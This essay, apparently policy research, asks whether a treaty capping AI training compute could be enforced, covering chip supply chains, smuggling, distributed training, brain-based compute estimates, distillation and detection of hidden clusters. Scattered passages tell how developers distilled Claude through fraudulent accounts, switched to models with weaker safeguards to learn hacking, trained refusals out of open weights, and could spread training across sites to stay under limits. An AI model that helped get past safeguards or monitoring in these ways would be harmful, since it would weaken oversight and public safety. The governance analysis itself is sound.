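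The total amount of AI hardware is growing much faster than price-performance. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Most of the difference comes from higher spending on AI chips, which rose from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A ban could end much of this growth by driving away buyers, even if it didn't change how much computing power a dollar buys.

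Measured by share, ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

But a violator needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year over those 21 months, the amount outside the five companies grew about fourfold even as its share shrank. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that governments could track nearly all AI hardware and still lose control if the small untracked remainder were enough for one dangerous training run.

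Each chip also does more than it used to. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 23 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four per chip. In 2023 the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents would have filled two servers. Now they take four or five chips, which together draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

Ordinary home computers are still far too slow for a training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has about a fifth of the H100's speed with sixteen-bit numbers. Running at half its peak, it would need about 300 years to reach the ceiling. If the speed of such cards doubles every 2.5 years with no change in price, one card will be able to do it within a year by the mid-2040s. If home computers become a problem for that threshold much sooner, the cause will be better training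 methods rather than cheaper hardware.

### The factories, and China's own

Manufacturing limits how fast AI chips spread. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making advanced chips, and ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print them. A third bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit right beside an AI chip's processor. This memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. In 2025, the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging. Inspectors who tracked those two inputs would see almost every leading AI chip before it was finished.

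Building such a supply chain in secret would be hard, since a single EUV machine weighs 165 tons. *The Closing Window* argues that no cheap alternative is likely soon, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

China is the exception, because it is building its own supply chain. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100, which dates from 2022. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030. Memory is the tightest constraint. Much of Huawei's 2026 production depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, or on slower types. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could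 stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American sales policy could matter more than any of these limits. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Having only 4 percent leaves China far behind in a race to build the largest models, but a ban has to deal with absolute amounts of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Even at low efficiency, it could perform more than 10^24 FLOP within a day. Control over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers therefore gives the United States and its allies a strong hold over every country except China, whose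 consent the draft treaty most needs.

### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of how well governments can track AI chips, and they have failed to stop large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

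The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false reports and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each is likely to sell. The two methods gave central figures of about 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty in the first comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

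The largest known case shows how a physical inspection can fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment alleging that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that the conspirators sent at least $510 million of them on to China within a few weeks. To satisfy auditors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a government inspection, two of them allegedly loosened the serial number labels with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas. Counting boxes and reading labels was not enough to discover the fraud, but switching on a random sample of the machines would have been.

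China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists this gap as consistent with large-scale smuggling. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, those servers would have the computing power of more than 2,000 H100s and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a week.

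The United States tightened its rules in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that report what they do. It also restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A violator who can rent computing may not need to own any chips, and Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split the work among several others.

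These leaks are probably larger than they would be under a treaty that China had signed. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China today, so dealers advertise them and buyers run them openly in data centres, which a signatory would have to forbid. But export controls can let through 3 percent of the world's chips and still slow a rival down, whereas 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 41,000 clusters of the size that the draft treaty leaves unregistered. If even one of these clusters is dangerous, the authorities would need to stop leaks thousands of times smaller than the ones they now miss.

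### Training across many sites

Distributed training lets separate sites train one model over ordinary network links, so a developer has much less need to gather chips in one building. This makes scattered chips matter more for enforcement.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time. At each step, every chip calculates a change to the model's parameters, and the chips average these changes before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each group of chips may have to exchange tens of gigabytes every few seconds, which only special cables inside a data centre can carry. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then exchanges only the total change with the other sites. In DeepMind's experiments, eight groups of chips communicated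 500 times less than usual and produced an equally good model.

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The sites compressed each change to one byte per parameter, so an exchange came to about 10 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, and 96 percent when all the sites were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In early 2026, a group of volunteers and companies trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, over the internet. Its size and the 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) it was trained on imply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, but half the amount at which the draft treaty's ban begins.

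A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten such clusters at separate sites would take three months, even after losing a fifth of their speed to communication, and would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. No single site would exceed the limit for unregistered chips, so the slowdown is too small to stop developers from evading a per-site limit by spreading training across sites.

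Copies of the model also drift apart when they train separately for longer or in greater numbers, and averaging them then wastes some of the work. Each site must also hold the entire model. Training normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total, can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. *The Closing Window* therefore mentions a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters as one possible answer, along with a lower limit on chips and a search for suspicious traffic by internet providers.

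Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to restrict the connections between chips. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send written answers to users but too slow to exchange parameters. That would work on registered chips. For hidden ones, they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites act as one large one.

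### If the factories stopped

The draft treaty allows chipmaking to continue as long as new AI chips go to monitored sites. A stricter treaty could halt production of new AI chips. Premise 2 would then largely fail, because new designs account for nearly all of the recent gain in price-performance. Chips outside the monitoring system would become scarce and expensive, and their number would slowly decline.

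The decline would be slower than the commonly cited lifetimes of three or four years suggest. Developers stop using a leading chip to train their largest models a median of 3.9 years after its release, but they do so because better chips have arrived. Chips fail more slowly. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty processors or memory in 54 days. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent would have failed in a year. At that rate, a violator who hid 100 chips could still run half of them after seven years and 15 after twenty, or more by using them gently and keeping some as spares.

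Halting hardware progress would also delay the fall in training costs by less than one might expect. The table shows how long the cost of training a given AI would take to fall a thousandfold in two cases: if hardware price-performance stayed fixed, and if it improved 1.4-fold a year, about midway between Epoch AI's two rates.

| Yearly fall in training compute needed | Chips keep improving | Chips stay the same |
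|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.7 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |

Stopping the factories adds more than three years if training methods improve slowly, and about five months if they improve tenfold a year. The halt would also have to cover more than AI chips. TSMC makes phone processors as well, and if gaming cards kept improving, they would eventually provide the computing power that the treaty had removed from the market.

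### What one brain's worth of computing costs

So far the cost of a dangerous project has only fallen. If there is a lowest possible cost, and inspectors can find projects of that size, a limit could last indefinitely. Estimates of this minimum usually start from the human brain, as Matthew Barnett's figure of 10^24 FLOP does.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would suffice to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One of his methods counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. Allowing between 1 and 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. A person who has learned for about 32 years has lived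 10^9 seconds, so:

   *10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP*

An H100 running at half its eight-bit peak performs about 10^15 operations a second, which by this estimate roughly equals one brain. The whole calculation would take about 280,000 H100-hours. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, that would cost about $650,000, or $1.3 million with the slower sixteen-bit numbers.

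The true minimum could be lower, because a chip only has to run whatever learning method the neurons carry out, and software might do this with far fewer operations than it would take to imitate each neuron. Steven Byrnes, whose analysis of algorithmic progress is much more sceptical than most, still thinks that a human-level AI could run on a single gaming card once somebody discovers the right algorithm. At 10^14 operations a second, 32 years of learning would take 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in ten weeks. The requirement could be lower still, because much of the brain controls breathing, balance and movement, and a person sleeps for a third of those years. The dangerous capability level may also be well below general human ability, since a system could design a pathogen without having most other human skills.

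There are equally good reasons to think 10^24 is too low. Evolution produced the newborn brain through a very long search. Ajeya Cotra, also writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations, 10^17 times as many as in one human life. If developers had to repeat even a tiny part of that search, no hidden project could manage it.

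I doubt that they would have to repeat it each time, however.

Evolution passed on its results through the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Discovering an equally good learning method may take enormous effort, but others could then copy it as easily as any other file. The evolutionary figure is therefore a reason to expect the discovery to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to expect the method to be expensive once it is published.

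A more practical objection is that no known method learns as efficiently as a person. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much text. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times 10^24 FLOP and still fell short of general human ability, so today's methods need far more than 10^24 FLOP to reach it. Nobody has shown that computers can close the whole gap in learning efficiency.

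### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum on the energy each operation needs. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each sixteen-bit operation, over 200 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio, but still very large.

Ordinary silicon chips will reach their limits much earlier. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that such chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than in 2023, when they made the estimate. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. Matching an H100's speed would then take 3.5 watts instead of 700, and the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty leaves unregistered would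 take 56 watts, about as much as a laptop.

These limits apply to energy per operation. No known law sets a minimum number of operations a machine needs to learn something, so the brain remains the only guide to that number.

### How high the minimum would have to be

Suppose that the lowest possible training compute is *F*, and that a violator is willing to keep a hidden cluster running for *T* seconds. At 10^15 operations a second for each H100-equivalent, the smallest cluster that can finish is:

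   *n = F / (10^15 × T)*

For a limit to last, inspectors must be able to find every cluster of *n* or more, including clusters that violators have split among several sites. With two years of running time, Carlsmith's range gives very different results:

| Operations per second to match a brain | Training compute for one human life | H100-equivalents needed for two years | Power at the limit of silicon chips |
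|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | less than 1 | under 1 watt |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 56 watts |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 5,600 watts |

In the first case, no inspectorate could find the project. In the second, it would have to find every group of sixteen H100s, and if the long-run trend continues, a single gaming card will be as fast as such a group by about 2041. The third case is much better for the enforcer, because the project would need 1,600 H100s on today's hardware, and these draw over a megawatt. Even with perfect silicon chips, the project would draw ten times as much power as a gaming card does now, although it would fit in a cupboard.

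A high minimum compute requirement is therefore not enough by itself to make limits last. The minimum would have to be around 10^26 FLOP or more, either because the brain does more computing than Carlsmith's middle estimate or because machines never learn as efficiently as the brain. Less capable systems would also have to pose no serious danger. And governments would have to stop chips from improving, or keep track of the improved ones, before 1,600 H100-equivalents shrink to the size of a household appliance.

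## How capability spreads once one developer has a dangerous model

A minimum training cost protects a limit only against people who have to train their own model. Premise 3 is that once one dangerous model exists, others can get its abilities cheaply, either by training their own model on its answers or by obtaining the model itself. Training on its answers usually saves less than people alarmed about it suggest. Obtaining a copy saves nearly the whole cost, because running the model takes only a few chips, while training it took thousands.

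### How distillation works

Developers call the model that learns by distillation the student and the stronger model the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities. The developer runs both models on the same text and compares the teacher's probability *p* for each possible next token *w* with the student's probability *q*:

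   *mismatch = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))*

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 60 percent, "sofa" 20 percent and "carburettor" almost zero. Ordinary text would show the student only the word the writer chose. The teacher's probabilities also show that "sofa" is likely and "carburettor" is not, so the student learns more from each sentence.

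A developer can get the full list of probabilities from its own models or from open-weight ones, but companies that sell access to a model normally return only its text. Outsiders therefore use a simpler method. They collect questions, have the teacher answer them and show its working, and discard answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run. Then they train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts or write practice tasks for it.

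DeepSeek used the simpler method in January 2025 to train smaller models on the answers of R1, its reasoning model. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares the students from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with their teacher on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
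|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The largest student is about a twentieth of that size but kept most of R1's score on all three tests. The smallest student did well on MATH but kept little of R1's ability in science. GPQA, the science test, has four choices per question, so guessing alone would score 25 percent.

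The distillation itself took very little computing. Ho estimates that it needed around 4 billion tokens of text. One pass through that text with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about 14 hours. The draft treaty forbids further training of an existing model only above 10^23 FLOP, over a hundred times as much, so that limit would not prohibit a project like this. But the distillation took so little computing because the student was already a strong model. Judging by the figure for the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family, Alibaba had used nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, about as much as R1 itself took.

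Ho weakly guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer approach a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ho treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed in that case, because the training recipe had other parts. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the smaller model does much worse on some tests. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The savings can be far larger for a single narrow skill. On MATH alone, the distilled Qwen models needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than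 ordinary models with the same score.

If the compute a secret project needs falls two- to tenfold a year, a fivefold saving from distillation shortens the life of a limit by eight months to a little over two years. A hundredfold saving on a narrow skill shortens it by two to almost seven years. Distillation is therefore a much greater threat to a limit on a narrow skill such as designing pathogens than to a limit on general intelligence.

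Developers also copy ideas. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho doubts that such copying can close a tenfold gap in compute, partly because leaders copy followers too. The remaining gap matters in a race between companies, but it doesn't help an enforcer, who needs to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

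### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not sell access to it in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

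The numbers soon grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Of the exchanges it observed between May and July, Anthropic attributed over 151 million to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 from the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. It gave no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

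Collecting a useful amount of text requires far fewer exchanges than the largest campaigns used. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges. At that average length, about half a million exchanges would provide the 4 billion tokens that sufficed for the R1 students. That is close to the size of the Xiaomi campaign, the smallest that Anthropic counted in September. Anthropic detected that campaign, but banning an account does not recover the answers already collected through it.

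The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further than Anthropic in a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from other models.

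The advisory's summary gives no measurement to support the word "core", and some of its details cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after both DeepSeek models came out. The agencies may have confused V3 and R1 with later DeepSeek models.

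None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Alibaba also did not reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, whose article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

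Moonshot answered more fully in July, after the White House official Michael Kratsios accused it of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own design, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes another employee, Randy Xia, who pointed out that K3 came out only 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July. Xia joked that building a frontier model in that time would be a Guinness world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence.

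Xia's dates are good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K3 from Fable's answers. They don't rule out a late round of training on those answers, because distillation can be a short final step. The September advisory maintains that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data.

Chinese officials rejected the accusations but defended distillation. In the first official reply on K3, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the commerce ministry denied any distillation of American models and argued that companies in both countries commonly distil. After the advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded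 accusations and smears* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the charges smears.

Anthropic's counts are good evidence of how much text left its servers, but not of how much the models trained on that text improved. All the accusers also have reasons to make Chinese progress look copied. Premise 3 rests only on the fact that a company selling access to a model finds it hard to stop buyers from training on its answers, so it doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The two governments disagree mainly about whether such training is wrong.

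In Anthropic's experiments, a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from a teacher model's answers even when they contained little about those subjects, because the student had learned to reason better in general. Filtering out dangerous questions therefore does not make the remaining answers safe to hand over. The student also does not inherit the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with an attack.

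### How quickly open-weight models follow

Distillation is one of several reasons open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average delay at three months in October 2025. By May 2026 it was four months. That gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The delay is longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months for the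 next version, GLM-5.3, in October. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the delay has grown again.

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could already turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A developer can respond to such misuse of a closed model by blocking the customer or withdrawing the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also gives little protection, because anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI calls the resulting risk irreversible.

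Capability takes somewhat longer to reach models small enough for consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. This finding is based on test scores, and the models distilled from R1 are a reason not to read too much into it. As models shrink, they lose knowledge faster than skill at exercises, so a model on a home computer may match the previous year's best model in mathematics and still know much less biology.

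These delays come from an open race in which companies choose to publish their weights. A ban would make this illegal, and most companies would presumably obey, so the usual four months do not predict how quickly a forbidden model would spread. The delay could range from a few hours if someone leaked the model to several years if its developer kept it secure.

### Why running a model is harder to police than training it

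Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. R1 uses about 7 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes, or about 4 × 10^14 for an answer of 5,000 tokens, which one H100 can do in less than half a second. Training R1 took about ten billion times as many operations as writing that answer.

Memory is the tighter constraint. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window*. Thirteen H100s or four of Nvidia's newer B300s can hold that much, and either group is too small to require registration under the draft treaty. Renting thirteen H100s at March 2026 prices costs about $270,000 a year. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours.

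The draft treaty can leave small clusters alone because it assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once such a model exists, authorities must control who runs it. They would have to detect forbidden uses, or ensure that chips run only approved models, on the small clusters that the treaty now leaves alone. Authorities can enforce a rule against training by watching a few very large sites for months at a time, but a dangerous model can produce a harmful answer in seconds.

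How bad this is depends on what makes the model dangerous. Someone who wants help designing a pathogen may need only one copy. A state that wants the model to replace thousands of AI researchers needs to run many copies at once, which takes far more chips. Peter Barnett accepts that some abilities may appear only when a model runs for so long, or in so many copies, that it needs clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor. The difference between policing training and policing use is therefore greatest for abilities that require only one small installation.

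Deleting the model cannot yet solve the problem because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and repeatedly saves the model. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy, someone might read the weights from signals that leak from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to try. A state that destroyed every copy of its dangerous model could not convince its rivals that it had, so they would have a reason to keep theirs.

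### Stopping the first dangerous training run

Peter Barnett concludes from these facts that governments must prevent the first dangerous model from being trained, because controlling it afterwards may be prohibitively difficult. He defines dangerous models broadly, to include any that can cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that can, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it could not harm anyone itself.

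*The Closing Window* sorts fifteen developments by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new AI methods and gains from running models longer; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
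| Reversible | Defeating the monitoring on chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence |

Peter Barnett made these judgements without formal scoring, but they follow a sensible pattern. The five developments in the top row all spread knowledge or files. Governments can confiscate a chip or replace a broken monitor, but they cannot make people forget a published method. For a model that spreads by itself, the paper cites proposals as extreme as shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, and expresses doubt that even these would be enough.

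The rating seems too severe for a dangerous model that its developer has trained but not released. If one company holds the model on monitored machines, authorities can watch that company, as Peter Barnett recommends, though they cannot be certain that no copy leaked before they arrived. That uncertainty justifies the rating if no breakout is acceptable anywhere. But if some risk is acceptable, a secret model in one guarded building is a far smaller problem than one that thousands of people have downloaded.

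Governments would also struggle to know which training run to stop. Peter Barnett warns that they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so he recommends acting early, which means forbidding some runs that would have been harmless. Developers would lose products as a result, and they would dispute the bans because nobody could show that the forbidden runs would have been dangerous.

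### What is left without a teacher

Distillation, like other ways of catching up, is much less of a threat if a halt comes before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because student models are seldom much more capable than their teachers. Ho similarly argues that companies can catch up with the leader by copying but need discoveries of their own to overtake it. A violator would have to close the remaining gap to a dangerous model by training, which is what a compute threshold is designed to catch.

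Existing models could still help with that work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to improve its training systems and research new model designs, and Zhipu used it to filter training data and judge the results. With this kind of help, a developer can build a model more capable than the one that helped, just as a research assistant can contribute to a discovery that neither the assistant nor the employer could have made alone. An early halt would not remove this help, because many people already have copies of open-weight models that can do some of the work.

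Developers can also withhold a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not made generally available, although Chinese companies were collecting millions of Claude's answers at the time. The lack of observed attempts is weak evidence about how hard anyone tried, but better evidence that companies can distil little from a model they can't access.

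Withholding a dangerous model works only if every developer with a comparable model does the same. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold access to. Other developers can exploit such differences. According to Anthropic, when safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to learn hacking from Fable, its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the protections to be weaker.

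Neither measure helps against theft of a dangerous model's weights, since the thief doesn't need to train anything. Premise 3 is therefore largely right about copies of the model itself, but only partly right about distillation, which gives others some of a model's abilities with usefully fewer resources than developing them from scratch. The risk also remains under a limit that lets one licensed project go further than everyone else. If that project sold access to its model, others could distill it, and the project would have to guard a terabyte of weights for as long as the limit was meant to last.

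## How small a secret training project inspectors could find

Someone who can neither copy nor steal a dangerous model has to train one, and that takes chips. The draft treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. But the best public estimate is that authorities can reliably find hidden sites only if they have at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, over 600 times that limit. Premise 4 is that inspectors cannot find forbidden projects below some size by tolerable means. If inspectors had only physical search, this would already be true of clusters far larger than the treaty allows. How much this matters depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs.

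The estimate comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking an agreement must be controlled. Authorities must therefore stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, monitor every new chip, and find existing chips that are unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether each task is harder when the dangerous project is smaller. They cover only specialised AI chips and consider what is technically possible, not what courts or governments would allow.

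### Chips that authorities already know about

In a monitored building, authorities can combine resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of work the owner has declared. If doubts remain, they can cut the building's power. These measures work just as well when a dangerous project needs few chips, because inspectors watch every chip. But monitoring then costs more, because more owners have enough chips to cheat.

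The tools for checking what a chip is doing are not ready, as David (in Somerville) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), so enforcing a treaty signed today would probably depend heavily on shutting data centres down by cutting their power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concludes that a serious effort could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable within a few years.

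To keep new chips from being diverted, authorities would track each one from the factory to a monitored building, refuse almost all transfers elsewhere, and halt production at any factory they could not track. Future chips could also be designed so that authorities can check their location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that reply to signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. Such chips would need better protection against tampering than today's have.

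Small chip thefts become more useful to a violator as projects need fewer chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no size at which tracking stops working. A secret chip factory might become feasible if dangerous projects could use much cruder chips. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

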